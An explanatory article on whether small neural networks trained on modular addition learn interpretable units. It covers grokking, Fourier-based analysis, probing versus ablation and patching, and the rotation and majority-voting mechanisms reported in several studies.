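# Whether neural networks learn interpretable units in algorithmic tasks such as modular arithmetic

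## What it means for a network to learn an interpretable unit

An interpretable unit is a part of a trained neural network whose behaviour a person can describe in terms of the network's task. Researchers have looked for such units in networks that recognise images or write text, but the question of whether networks learn them is easiest to pose for much smaller networks that solve one exactly defined problem. The most studied problem of this kind is modular addition, which means adding two whole numbers and keeping only the remainder after division by a fixed number, the modulus.

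Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a small network to add modulo 113 and recorded the activity of one neuron for every possible pair of inputs. The activity formed a regular wave that went through 42 full cycles as an input number ran from 0 to 112. Nobody had built waves into the network, which was trained only on pairs of numbers and their correct sums. The neuron may represent something, such as the position of a number on a dial, but establishing this requires a definition of "represents" and tests that go well beyond looking at the wave.

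Candidates for a unit include a single neuron, a group of neurons, an attention head, and an expert (one of several small sub-networks from which a learned router selects). A unit can also be a direction. A layer of 512 neurons produces 512 numbers, its activations, which define a point in a 512-dimensional space. The individual neurons are one basis, or choice of axes, for that space. A fixed mixture of neurons gives a direction that may have a meaning none of the neurons has alone. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that individual neurons often respond strongly to several apparently unrelated concepts, and that researchers have increasingly turned from neurons to directions for this reason.

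### The task and the network

Modular addition works like adding hours on a twelve-hour clock, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. Modulo 113, the dial has 113 marks, and 55 + 71 = 126 passes the top once and lands on 13. Each number a corresponds to an angle, a/113 of a full turn. Adding two numbers means turning by one angle and then by the other, and because a full turn returns to the starting point, the final position gives the sum modulo 113.

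The network receives each number as a one-hot vector, a list of 113 entries that are all 0 except for a 1 in that number's position. Any two of these vectors differ in exactly two places, so 5 is no closer to 6 than it is to 90. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) describes such inputs as symbols with "no internal structure" and compares the task to a Sudoku, because the network is given part of the addition table and must fill in the rest. Reassigning the vectors among the numbers before training would not change the problem. If a circle appears inside the trained network, it therefore comes from the sums rather than from the way the numbers were encoded.

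The first layer, the embedding, replaces each one-hot list with a list of learned numbers (128 in Nanda and colleagues' network). A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function, usually ReLU, which keeps positive sums and turns negative ones into zero. The last layer produces 113 scores, called logits, one for each possible answer, and the network's answer is the one with the highest score.

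The simplest design, a two-layer network, has a single hidden layer of neurons between input and output. *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023) presents one that adds modulo 67 with 24 neurons. The network looks up a list of 24 numbers for each input, adds the two lists, sets the negative entries to zero and converts the result into scores.

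A transformer, the design behind current language models, also has attention. It reads a sequence of positions, here the first number, the second number and an equals sign, and gives its answer at the equals sign. An attention head learns to compute three short lists of numbers at each position, called a query, a key and a value. The better the query at the equals sign matches the key at another position, the more weight that position gets. The weights are positive and sum to one, and the head outputs the weighted average of the values. The feedforward block then processes each position separately. It contains the neurons, including the one with 42 cycles.

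Training adjusts all the weights in small steps so that the right answers score higher. Nanda and colleagues trained on 30 per cent of the table's 113 × 113 = 12,769 ordered pairs of numbers and tested on the rest. A network can get the training pairs right by memorising them, but memorised answers are of little use on the pairs held back.

Power and colleagues found that a network can fit its training examples long before it generalises. They trained a transformer on half the table for division modulo 97. It got nearly all the training examples right in under 1,000 steps, showed very little sign of generalising before step 100,000, and took close to a million steps to reach the same accuracy on unseen examples. They named this late generalisation grokking. It appeared when the training set was close to the minimum size needed to generalise at all; with more data, the two accuracies rose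 more or less together. On one operation, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network did not generalise within the training time they allowed, even when trained on 95 per cent of the table.

Grokking is useful for studying units because it lets researchers compare a network that only fits the training pairs with a later version of the same network that also generalises. Power and colleagues plotted the output weights of a network that had learned modular addition, joined each number to the number 8 larger, and obtained a ring. The structure was clearer in networks trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. But such structure does not guarantee a general solution. Pearce and colleagues describe a small network, trained without weight decay, that began to generalise and then went back to memorising while its embedding remained periodic.

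### Splitting a list of numbers into waves

The standard tool for detecting waves is the discrete Fourier transform. Hold the second input fixed, let the first run from 0 to 112, and write down the neuron's activity each time. The result is a list of 113 numbers, x₀ to x₁₁₂. Any such list is a sum of a constant and 56 pairs of waves:

$$x_n = m + \sum_{k=1}^{56}\left[A_k\cos\frac{2\pi k n}{113} + B_k\sin\frac{2\pi k n}{113}\right]$$

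Here m is the average of the list and k is the frequency, the number of full waves in one run through all the residues (the possible remainders, 0 to 112). A is the sum of the products of each list entry and the matching value of the cosine wave with frequency k, multiplied by 2/113. The sum is large if the list rises and falls in step with the wave, because most products are then positive; otherwise, positive and negative products cancel. The same calculation with the sine wave gives B, and A and B together determine the wave's height and where it starts. The 56 pairs and the average make 113 numbers, as many as in the original list, so the transform loses no information.

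The power at a frequency is A² + B². A unit's Fourier concentration is the share of its power, excluding the average, that lies at its strongest frequency. Neurons in the same layer that share a strongest frequency form a frequency group. Any list of numbers, even a random one, can be split into waves, so the fact that a unit's values can be split this way is not evidence that the network has learned anything meaningful. A high concentration is evidence, provided it clearly exceeds the baseline, which is the value the measure takes when the network has learned nothing meaningful.

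A wave of frequency 42 looks jagged when the numbers are in their usual order, because each step from n to n + 1 covers more than a third of a cycle. If the numbers are read in steps of 35 instead (0, 35, 70, 105, 27 and so on), the wave becomes one smooth cycle, since 35 × 42 is one more than a multiple of 113. Because 113 is prime, such a reordering exists for every frequency, and because the labels are arbitrary, nothing in the task favors one frequency over another. Which frequencies a network learns depends on the seed, the random starting point of a training run. The network trained by Pearce and colleagues used frequencies 4, 5, 7 and 26, and they stress that there is nothing special about those four.

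### Tuned, decodable, used

Saying that a neuron "represents" a number at frequency 42 can mean three things: the neuron is tuned to the number, so its activity changes with the number in a regular way; an observer can decode the number from that activity; or the network uses the neuron to produce its answer. Papers often move from one claim to another, although each needs its own evidence.

A record of a unit's activity and a Fourier transform are enough to show that it is tuned, but the record can mislead about what it is tuned to. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, discuss a unit in a language model that becomes active whenever the Golden Gate Bridge comes up. It might be a unit for bridges in general or for famous landmarks, and one can narrow the choice only by finding that it responds weakly to other bridges and landmarks.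 They add that even a very specific correlate may not count as a representation, because some accounts also require it to play a causal role in the behaviour. The arithmetic case shows why one might want that requirement. If every weight leading out of the neuron is set to zero, its wave stays as regular as before, but the answer no longer depends on it.

Researchers decode a quantity from a network's activations by training a linear probe, a simple readout that forms a weighted sum of them. The probe can fail even when neurons are tuned to that quantity. A single wave passes through almost every level twice per cycle, once rising and once falling, so one neuron's activity usually leaves more than one number possible. Two neurons with the same frequency, a quarter of a cycle apart, together fix a point on a circle. Because 113 is prime, the 113 numbers fall on 113 different points, and a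 linear probe can tell them apart.

A probe can also succeed at reading a property that the network never learned. In an embedding with random, untrained weights, the 113 lists of 128 numbers are almost certainly linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. A probe that takes a weighted sum of the entries in each list can then assign any value to each list. If trained on all 113 input numbers, it could identify which of them are prime. Barez and colleagues recommend training the same probe on randomly assigned labels as a control and counting only the accuracy it achieves beyond that.

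Even a well-controlled probe does not show whether the network uses the information the probe reads. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, notes that early work largely assumed that it does. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, explain that a probe measures an association, which is equally consistent with some earlier part of the network driving both the unit and the answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) finds mismatches in both directions in transformers that count objects in images. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the positions that show objects, but replacing the activations there no longer affected the prediction. In the middle layers, replacing them flipped predictions even though probes recovered little about the count.

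Showing that a network uses a unit requires intervening on it. In ablation, researchers set the unit's activation to zero or to its average and measure what the network can no longer do. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning for a neuron. If accuracy falls, the network as it stands needs the unit, though the fall does not show what the unit does. The unit may still have been in use even if accuracy holds, because other neurons in its frequency group can carry the same wave. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that in language models, some attention heads become active only when the head that normally does the job is disabled, and one study found that such backups compensated for about 70 per cent of the lost effect.

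Activation patching is more selective. The experimenter runs the network on 55 + 71, where the answer is 13, and on 60 + 71, where it is 18, then repeats the first run with one unit's activation copied from the second. If the answer moves from 13 towards 18, the unit carries information that distinguishes 55 from 60, and there is direct evidence that the network uses it for those inputs. As Joshi and colleagues insist, this does not show that the unit is the only route by which the information travels.

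The direction of copying also matters. Copying a unit's activation from the wrong run into the right one tests whether the correct answer depends on that unit, while copying from the right run into the wrong one tests whether the unit is enough to restore the correct answer. If a later neuron responds only when two units both carry the correct signal, corrupting either unit breaks the answer, but repairing only one doesn't restore it. If either signal is enough, repairing one unit restores the answer, but corrupting only one doesn't break it. Patching one unit at a time in a single direction can therefore miss units that contribute to the answer.

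### What exact tasks offer, and where they stop

All of this is harder on natural text, because nobody can list every sentence and the right label for a sentence is often debatable. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a patching result holds only for the kind of prompts the experimenter tried. With modular addition, the correct answer is known for every input and a researcher can run all 12,769 of them, so a statement about a neuron's tuning can be based on its entire behaviour rather than a sample. Training also takes little compute. Power and colleagues note that a single graphics processor suffices, so researchers can easily repeat an experiment over many seeds to see whether a finding is stable.

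However, knowing which function a network computes does not reveal how it computes it. Addition modulo 113 can be done by looking up the answer in a table of 12,769 entries, by adding normally and subtracting 113 when the sum is 113 or more, or by rotating around a circle. All three methods give the same answer for every input, so comparing inputs and outputs cannot distinguish them. Joshi and colleagues compare such cases to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet.

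Each method would lead us to expect different units. If the network stores a table, we would expect neurons that respond to particular pairs of inputs. If it uses ordinary addition, we would expect one unit that grows steadily with the sum and another that marks when the sum has passed 112. If it uses rotation, we would expect waves, which is what Nanda and colleagues found. But finding waves does not fully identify the method, because a network can combine them in more than one way. It can multiply the sines and cosines of the two inputs, or it can add the two waves first and use the nonlinearity of its neurons for the rest of the computation.

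## A small transformer that adds modulo 113

Nanda and colleagues concluded that their network multiplies the sines and cosines of the two inputs. They reached this conclusion by looking for patterns in the finished network's weights and activations, then checking whether those patterns alone were enough to add correctly.

The network is a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and a feedforward block of 512 ReLU neurons. Training ran for 40,000 steps with weight decay, and each step used the full training set of about 3,800 pairs of numbers. The network soon gave the right answer on every training pair, but its accuracy on the remaining pairs stayed low until about step 10,000, then rose to nearly 100 per cent.

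### Adding by rotation

In the method they propose, the embedding first places each input number on several circles, each with its own frequency. On the circle of frequency k, the number a sits at the angle wₖa, where wₖ = 2πk/113. The embedding holds that point's coordinates, cos(wₖa) and sin(wₖa).

Attention and the feedforward block then combine the two inputs. The network must add the two angles, but it holds coordinates, so it needs the formulas for the coordinates of a sum:

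$$\cos w_k(a+b)=\cos w_ka\,\cos w_kb-\sin w_ka\,\sin w_kb$$

$$\sin w_k(a+b)=\sin w_ka\,\cos w_kb+\cos w_ka\,\sin w_kb$$

Each term on the right multiplies a function of a by a function of b. This multiplication is the hard part for a neural network, because its layers mostly form weighted sums.

Finally, the last layer scores every possible answer c by turning back through the angle that belongs to c:

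$$\text{score}(c)=\sum_k \alpha_k\cos w_k(a+b-c)$$

The α's are positive numbers that set how much each frequency contributes. Every cosine equals 1 when c is the correct answer and is smaller for any other c. For a given c, cos wₖ(a+b−c) is a weighted sum of the two coordinates already computed. The weights, cos(wₖc) and sin(wₖc), are the same for all inputs, so this step needs no further products of the inputs.

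For example, 55 + 71 is 13 modulo 113. At frequency 1, 55 lies at 175.2 degrees, with coordinates (−1.00, 0.08), and 71 lies at 226.2 degrees, with coordinates (−0.69, −0.72). The first formula gives 0.69 + 0.06 = 0.75 and the second gives 0.66. The point (0.75, 0.66) lies at 41.4 degrees, the position of 13. The answer 13 therefore scores 1, but the wrong answer 14, at the next position on the circle, scores 0.998.

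A gap that small makes 13 and 14 almost equally likely, because the network turns scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each probability proportional to the exponential of its score. To make 13 a hundred times as likely as 14, the network would have to multiply its scores by about 3,000, which weight decay discourages.

Adding a second frequency, such as 56, helps rule out 14, because moving from 13 to 14 is almost half a turn at that frequency and 14 scores about −1. But moving from 13 to 15 is almost a full turn, so 15 scores 0.998 at frequency 56, and it also scores 0.994 at frequency 1. Each frequency gives high scores to some wrong answers, so the network needs a set of frequencies that don't all give high scores to the same ones. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed uses frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The table gives the scores of four possible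 answers to 55 + 71 if these five count equally.

| Answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 14 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −2.0 |
| 21 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.4 |
| 29 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |

The highest-scoring wrong answers are now 29 and 110, which are 16 above and 16 below 13 modulo 113. Each scores about 2.6, while 13 scores 5. Doubling the scores is enough to make 13 about a hundred times as likely as either.

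### Waves in the weights and activations

The embedding's Fourier transform has substantial power at only six of the 56 possible frequencies, and the later parts of the network make significant use of five of them. Splitting the scores into waves over both inputs gives 12,769 components, of which only 20 matter. These are the products of a sine or cosine of a with a sine or cosine of b, four at each of the five frequencies.

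The attention patterns are periodic too. At the equals sign, each head attends almost entirely to a and b. The share that goes to a is one half, plus a wave in a, minus the same wave in b. With a single frequency for each head, this formula explains between 97.9 and 99.1 per cent of the variance in the four heads' attention. Each head multiplies that share by a value. In two of the heads, the value is a wave of the same frequency, so their output contains products of waves of the kind the formulas require. The other two heads have opposite attention patterns and nearly identical values, so together they amplify the embedding's waves. Later studies have revised this account of what attention and the neurons each contribute. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* mentions two representations, nicknamed "clock" and "pizza", that Zhong and colleagues identified in 2023.

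Most of the neurons have a simple description. Nanda and colleagues fitted each neuron's activity with a formula made of sines and cosines of a and b at a single frequency, and products of two of these. For 433 of the 512 neurons, the formula explains more than 85 per cent of the variance over all input pairs. A formula with a dozen or so adjustable numbers would explain only about 0.1 per cent of the variance in 12,769 random values, so chance cannot account for the fit. The neurons' effects on the output scores are also separated by frequency. For example, the 44 neurons in the group for frequency 14 affect the scores almost entirely through a sine and a cosine of that frequency.

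The network represents the sum a + b in combinations of neurons. Ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of five frequencies, approximate the weights from the neurons to the scores with an error of about half a per cent. If the proposed method is right, activity along each direction should be proportional to the sine or cosine of wₖ(a+b). That function explains between 93 and 98 per cent of the variance, depending on the direction. The interpretable units in this network are therefore single neurons, which each have a frequency, and directions across many neurons, which each represent the sine or cosine of wₖ(a+b).

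### Removing frequencies

These fits show that the units are tuned to the inputs and that an observer can decode the sum from them. To test whether the network uses them, Nanda and colleagues altered the trained network and measured its loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to the correct answer. A network that spreads probability evenly over all 113 answers has a loss of 4.73.

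| Change to the finished network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons' activity with their fitted formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the parts of the neurons' activity that follow the sine or cosine of the sum | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the scores | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the neurons' activity | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the ten directions and keep everything else | 5.27 |

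The last row is the strongest evidence that the network depends on these directions, because without them it does worse than guessing uniformly. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores also raised the loss considerably, while removing any of the other 51 did not raise it. Several changes lowered the loss, which suggests that what lies outside the five frequencies is mostly noise left over from training. The improvements are small in absolute terms because the unaltered network already gives the right answer a probability of almost exactly 1.

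Replacing 433 neurons with their formulas shows that the formulas capture what matters about those neurons, but the formulas do not describe the other 79, which kept their original activity. The changes in the table also do not measure how much the network depends on any particular neuron.

Four more networks, trained from other seeds, each used a different set of three or four frequencies. Removing those frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, and removing all the others instead lowered it. Nanda and colleagues also varied the modulus, the number of layers and the share of pairs used for training. They report that every network that generalised after training with weight decay used some version of the method.

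The sum of cosines explained 95 per cent of the variance in the main network's scores, but only 64 per cent in one network trained on 80 per cent of the pairs. Networks trained with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons during training, differed more from the main network, and their embeddings were not sparse. With a fifth of the neurons switched off at a time, they used eight or nine frequencies, and the cosines explained 71 to 74 per cent of the variance, although the networks answered more than 99 per cent of the pairs correctly. Nanda and colleagues suspect that these networks had not trained for long enough and that dropout forces a network to keep spare copies of its computation.

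### Following the method through training

Once Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies the finished network uses, they could look for the method in versions saved earlier in training. They defined two progress measures, quantities that change gradually while accuracy on unseen pairs seems to stay flat.

Restricted loss is calculated using only the parts of the scores that follow the sine or cosine of the sum at the five frequencies. It is low if rotation alone would already give good answers. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after the five frequencies are removed. Removing them should spoil answers that come from rotation but not memorised ones, because a lookup table spreads its power over all frequencies.

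Up to about step 1,400, training loss and excluded loss fell together. The network was memorising and did not depend on the five frequencies. Between steps 1,400 and 9,400, training loss and test loss barely moved, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, so the network was increasingly using rotation to answer the training examples. Test loss collapsed only between steps 9,400 and 14,000, while the total size of the weights dropped sharply and the remaining weights became concentrated on a few frequencies.

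The network had therefore largely formed the method before the abrupt improvement. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Nanda attributes the delay to the memorised solution, which adds so much noise on unseen pairs that the network does much worse than random guessing. A fairly good rotation method cannot overcome that noise until training has removed most of it. Weight decay probably removes it, because rotation needs smaller weights than a lookup table for the same training loss. Without weight decay or a similar constraint, the networks never generalised, and excluded loss did not rise. The same phases appeared in the four networks from other seeds. All five finished memorising at around step 1,400, but the later phases came at different times.

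Barez and colleagues describe grokking as the controlled setting in which researchers have demonstrated progress measures most completely. They also point out that researchers usually develop such measures by analysing the finished mechanism, then apply them to earlier versions of the network. Nanda and colleagues tried a measure that does not require knowing the five frequencies. It computes excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies and takes the largest value, and the curves looked much the same. This measure still requires knowing that the network's method is built from waves, and none of these measures predicts when a network will start to generalise.

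### How natural the method is

Nanda told the podcast AXRP that recognising the method took a week and a half of staring at the weights, plus another week or two of refinement. He called it "emphatically not obvious in foresight", though the host, Daniel Filan, thought it made a lot of sense in hindsight. Nanda also knew of a DeepMind researcher who had arrived at the same algorithm independently.

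How strange the waves seem depends partly on how one describes the input. If the network took in two numbers and turned them into sines and cosines, that would look like a detour. But a one-hot vector gives 55 a position and no size, so the encoding has already changed the problem. Each one-hot vector is in effect a function on the residues, and the ideal output is another function of the same kind. The operation that produces it is called a convolution:

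$$(1_a * 1_b)(t)=\sum_s 1_a(t-s)\,1_b(s)=1_{a+b}(t)$$

The function 1ₐ equals 1 only at a, and addition and subtraction are modulo 113. For each t, the sum runs over every s, and both factors equal 1 only when s = b and t − s = a, so t = a + b. The Fourier transform is essentially the only change of basis that turns every convolution into separate multiplications, one for each frequency. By this argument, the waves follow almost entirely from the encoding and the operation.

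Ordinary addition may be a counterexample to this argument. Adding one-hot numbers without wrapping around is also a convolution, so we should expect waves there too. But a network might instead learn to convert each vector back into a magnitude and add the magnitudes. The experimental evidence that networks do this is weak, because it comes from a design that adds the two embeddings together, which more or less forces the result. If networks do use magnitudes for ordinary addition, the wrapping matters as well as the encoding. The difference between the two tasks would then lie in the training examples, since ordinary addition is the same as modular addition with a modulus larger than any sum.

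The convolution argument came months after the discovery of the method, and it would be more convincing if it had predicted the method. But mathematical explanations often start with something people have already observed and lead to predictions only later. One could also argue that the method was predictable, because teachers explain modular arithmetic with a clock. The network does much the same thing with several hands that move at different speeds, although it finds the answer by testing how far each candidate must turn back.

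### The same sums with pictures

The results may depend heavily on the one-hot encoding, so it is useful to look at a model that receives numbers in another form. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a diffusion model, which generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Handwritten letters from A to W stand for the numbers 0 to 22. The model receives pictures of two letters and must draw the letter for their sum modulo 23, which a separate image classifier then reads. The model is still a transformer, so the experiment changes the inputs and outputs more than the architecture.

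In the simplest version, each number has one fixed picture, which serves as a label much like a one-hot vector. This model also showed grokking. Its attention weights and values concentrated on four of the eleven possible frequencies (1, 3, 7 and 9), and the inputs to its feedforward neurons consisted mainly of products of waves from the two letters. Kim and colleagues then looked for the sum in those inputs. An image model has no list of scores to read directions from, so they estimated the directions from activations recorded with the correct picture in place. At the four frequencies, the formulas for the sine and cosine of a sum explained 87 to 96 per cent of the variance along these directions. At the other seven, they explained at most 1 per cent.

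With 256 different pictures of each letter, the same design failed to generalise, and making it wider did not help. It succeeded once Kim and colleagues added another feedforward block before the attention heads. This block grouped the pictures of each letter into a cluster. Accuracy on unseen pairs reached 94 per cent, and waves appeared again, at five frequencies. This fits the convolution argument fairly well, because the waves appeared after the model had reduced the pictures to something like labels.

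The waves are strongest at the start of the drawing process and fade as the letter takes shape. Kim and colleagues tested when the model does its arithmetic by replacing the unfinished drawing with a noisy picture of a wrong answer and letting the model continue. The model could correct the mistake when the replacement came early, but it corrected none from step 20 of 50 onward. Across several moduli and two sets of characters, the step at which correction failed closely tracked the step at which the power began to spread most abruptly to other frequencies (R² = 0.84).

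That match depends on how the model is trained. On a simpler version of the task, two models that learned to predict quantities other than the clean data could correct mistakes until steps 36 and 34, but the measure placed that change at steps 1 and 3. Kim and colleagues also do not report removing the frequencies to see whether the model can still add, so the evidence that the model uses its waves is weaker than for the network that adds modulo 113.

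## Two-layer networks examined neuron by neuron

In the transformer that adds modulo 113, attention does some of the multiplication, so a formula for a neuron describes only part of the computation. A two-layer network does all the multiplication in a single layer of neurons, so researchers can ask how much of its behaviour follows from describing those neurons one at a time.

### Adding with cosines

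Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, worked out weights that solve the task without any training. Each neuron has one weight for every value of the first number a, one for every value of the second number b, and one for every possible answer c. Gromov makes each of these lists a cosine wave, and all three have the same frequency k. With ω = 2πk/p, where p is the modulus, the weights are:

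$$u(a)=\cos(\omega a+\varphi_a),\qquad v(b)=\cos(\omega b+\varphi_b),\qquad w(c)=\cos(\omega c+\varphi_c)$$

The phases φ set where each wave starts. The neuron adds u(a) and v(b), squares the sum, and contributes that square times w(c) to the score of each answer c. Squaring replaces ReLU here because it makes the algebra exact.

The square of a sum of two cosines contains twice their product, and that product includes a wave in a + b. Multiplying by w(c) then gives a term cos(ω(a + b − c) + φₐ + φ_b − φ_c). If φ_c = φₐ + φ_b, the phases drop out, and this term is largest at the correct answer in every neuron. The other terms still depend on the neuron's phases, so they mostly cancel across neurons if those phases are random. Their sum grows with the square root of the number of neurons, while the sum of the useful terms grows in proportion to the number of neurons.

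Gromov then trained networks of this kind on about half of the addition table. Plain gradient descent produced periodic weights whose phases roughly followed the rule, and those produced by AdamW, a more elaborate training method, followed it more closely. The trained networks needed fewer neurons for perfect accuracy than the formula with random phases, because training can tune the phases to cancel better. Adding neurons only repeated the same frequencies with other phases. The networks also showed grokking without weight decay, so Nanda and colleagues' finding that generalisation required weight decay does not hold for every design.

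A theorem by Morwani and colleagues, restated in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), also gives a mathematical reason to expect this solution. It applies to squaring networks with at least 4(p − 1) neurons and the largest possible margin, which is the gap between the scores of the correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. In all such networks, each neuron's weights are cosines of a single frequency, the phases follow Gromov's rule, and every frequency appears. The theorem doesn't prove that training reaches this optimum, and it relies on an unusual measure of the size of the weights.

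### Neurons that are wrong on their own

He, Wang and colleagues, in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, studied how the cancellation works in a trained network. Their network adds modulo 23 with 512 ReLU neurons and uses the same weights for both inputs, so the two input phases are equal. Gromov's rule then makes the output phase twice the input phase. For most of the analysis, they trained on all 529 input pairs, which gave cleaner weights but left no unseen pairs for testing.

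Every neuron learned a single frequency, and the output phases were almost exactly double the input phases. All 11 possible frequencies appeared. Within each frequency group, the phases were spread evenly around the circle and the waves had similar heights.

The formulas for squaring also apply fairly well to this ReLU network. After training, He and colleagues replaced ReLU with squaring or the absolute value, and accuracy stayed at 100 per cent. When they replaced it with x or x³, accuracy fell to about 4 per cent, the rate expected from guessing among 23 answers. This is because ReLU(x) equals half of x plus half of |x|, and when the phases are evenly spaced, the contributions from x cancel across neurons while those from |x| remain. Like x², |x| has the same value for x and −x.

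With squaring, a neuron with phase φ gives answer c a score proportional to:

$$\cos^2\frac{\omega(a-b)}{2}\,\Big[\cos\omega(a+b-c)+2\cos(\omega c+2\varphi)+\cos\big(\omega(a+b+c)+4\varphi\big)\Big]$$

Only the first term in the brackets favours the correct sum. The second is twice as large and doesn't depend on the inputs. Each neuron gives its highest score to the same answer for every input pair, because its activity is never negative and only scales a fixed list of output weights. The neuron tends to be more active when a + b is close to that answer.

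Three neurons are enough to show how the errors cancel. Suppose they all have frequency 1, with phases of 0, 60 and 120 degrees, and the inputs are 5 and 9, so the correct answer is 14.

| Phase | Activity | Score for 0 | Score for 8 | Score for 14 | Score for 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.33 | 0.33 | −0.19 | −0.25 | −0.19 |
| 60° | 2.82 | −1.41 | −1.18 | 2.64 | 2.81 |
| 120° | 1.23 | −0.61 | 1.22 | −0.19 | −0.51 |
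| Total | | −1.70 | −0.15 | 2.19 | 2.11 |

The neurons' individual scores are highest for 0, 15 and 8, but their total is highest for 14, the correct answer. He et al. call this majority voting, although, unlike in an ordinary vote, the correct answer can win without being the top-scoring answer for any neuron.

In a frequency group of N neurons with evenly spaced phases, the second and third terms in the brackets cancel completely. The first term and the factor in front of it leave:

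$$\frac N2\cos\omega(a+b-c)+\frac N4\big[\cos\omega(2a-c)+\cos\omega(2b-c)\big]$$

Adding the 11 frequency groups turns these waves into separate peaks. In units of N/2, the correct answer scores 10.5, the answers 2a and 2b score 4.75 each, and every other answer scores −1. For 5 + 9, these false peaks are at 10 and 18. They do no harm if the weights are large enough to create a wide gap between the scores.

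He and colleagues also set the weights of 128 neurons by hand to test how much the variety of frequencies and phases matters. The average loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.029 with four and 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ with all 11. When the phases covered only a fifth of the circle, the loss was 4.82, worse than the 3.14 of a uniform guess. The method therefore needs varied frequencies and phases, but these results come from constructed networks and don't measure how much a trained network depends on any group of its neurons.

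### How a neuron gets its frequency

A neuron's weights are random before training and so contain a mixture of all frequencies. To explain why one of them takes over, He and colleagues follow three quantities for each frequency: the height α of its wave in the input weights, the height β of its wave in the output weights, and the misalignment δ, which is twice the input phase minus the output phase. For a squaring network that starts with small weights and trains on the full table, these quantities at first change approximately as follows:

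$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt}=2p\,\alpha\beta\cos\delta,\qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt}=p\,\alpha^2\cos\delta,\qquad \frac{d\delta}{dt}=-p\Big(4\beta+\frac{\alpha^2}{\beta}\Big)\sin\delta$$

The equations for one frequency in a neuron don't depend on any other frequency or neuron, so all the waves develop independently. Those with small misalignment grow fastest. If two waves start at the same height with misalignments of 10 and 80 degrees, the first initially grows almost six times as fast as the second. A wave with a misalignment above 90 degrees shrinks until its phases move closer together. Taller waves also align and grow faster, so a small early lead widens quickly.

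He and colleagues prove that if all frequencies start at the same height, the one with the smallest misalignment very probably comes to dominate. They call this a lottery ticket mechanism. A neuron's frequency therefore depends largely on its random starting weights, which helps explain why networks trained from different seeds can use different frequencies.

The proof covers only the period when the weights are small. Squaring also made training unstable in practice, because a few well-aligned neurons outgrew the rest. ReLU worked better, but in an experiment where each neuron started with a single frequency, small waves also appeared in the input weights at three and five times that frequency.

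### Square waves

One would expect waves at odd multiples of a frequency if the weights were turning into a square wave, which jumps between two levels. A square wave is the sum of a cosine and smaller waves at odd multiples of its frequency. The wave at three times the frequency is a third as high as the cosine, and the wave at five times is a fifth as high.

Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, reports that ReLU networks trained to add modulo 97 learn input weights close to square waves. The networks have 256 neurons and separate weights for the two inputs. Swaroop trained them with weight decay on 30 per cent of the addition table, using 15 seeds.

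Swaroop gave each neuron a periodicity score, which is the height of the strongest wave in its input weights divided by the average height over all frequencies. Random weights score 2 to 3, a pure cosine would score 48, and an ideal square wave would score about 16 because its power is spread over more frequencies. Most neurons scored above 7.5 and the rest below 5. Swaroop calls the high-scoring neurons structured, and in the three networks used to compare activation functions they made up about 233 of the 256. Setting the output of all the unstructured neurons to zero changed accuracy by only 0.04 percentage points on average. In every structured neuron, the three lists of weights had the same strongest frequency, and their phases followed Gromov's rule almost exactly.

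A ReLU neuron is easy to interpret when its input weights follow a square wave. If the weights are all +1 or −1, the weights for the two input numbers sum to 2 when both numbers lie in the positive half of the neuron's cycle, 0 when only one does, and −2 when neither does. ReLU outputs a positive value only for the sum of 2, so the neuron is active only when both numbers are in that half. In 128-neuron networks that Swaroop constructed without training, square-wave input weights gave 80 per cent accuracy and cosine weights gave 75 per cent. Cosines did better when squaring replaced ReLU.

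The learned weights only partly resemble a square wave. On average, 68 per cent of a neuron's input weights were close to its upper or lower level, compared with 100 per cent for a perfect square wave and about 30 per cent for a cosine. As Swaroop made the networks wider, the wave at three times the main frequency rose to 0.22 of the main wave's amplitude, and the wave at five times the main frequency rose to 0.07. In a true square wave, these ratios are 0.33 and 0.20.

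Swaroop's statistical test is less informative. It shows that square waves fit better relative to cosines in structured neurons than in unstructured ones, but cosines could still be the better fit for structured neurons. The test also sets the cosine's height to match the square wave, when it should match the weights.

The exact shape of the waves hardly affects the answers. Swaroop rebuilt the trained networks from four numbers per neuron: the frequency of its first list of input weights and the phase of each of its three lists of weights. The rebuilt networks got 99.9 per cent of unseen pairs right with square input waves and cosine output waves, and did equally well with cosines throughout. A short description of each neuron therefore explains almost all of these networks' accuracy.

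### What idealised weights reveal

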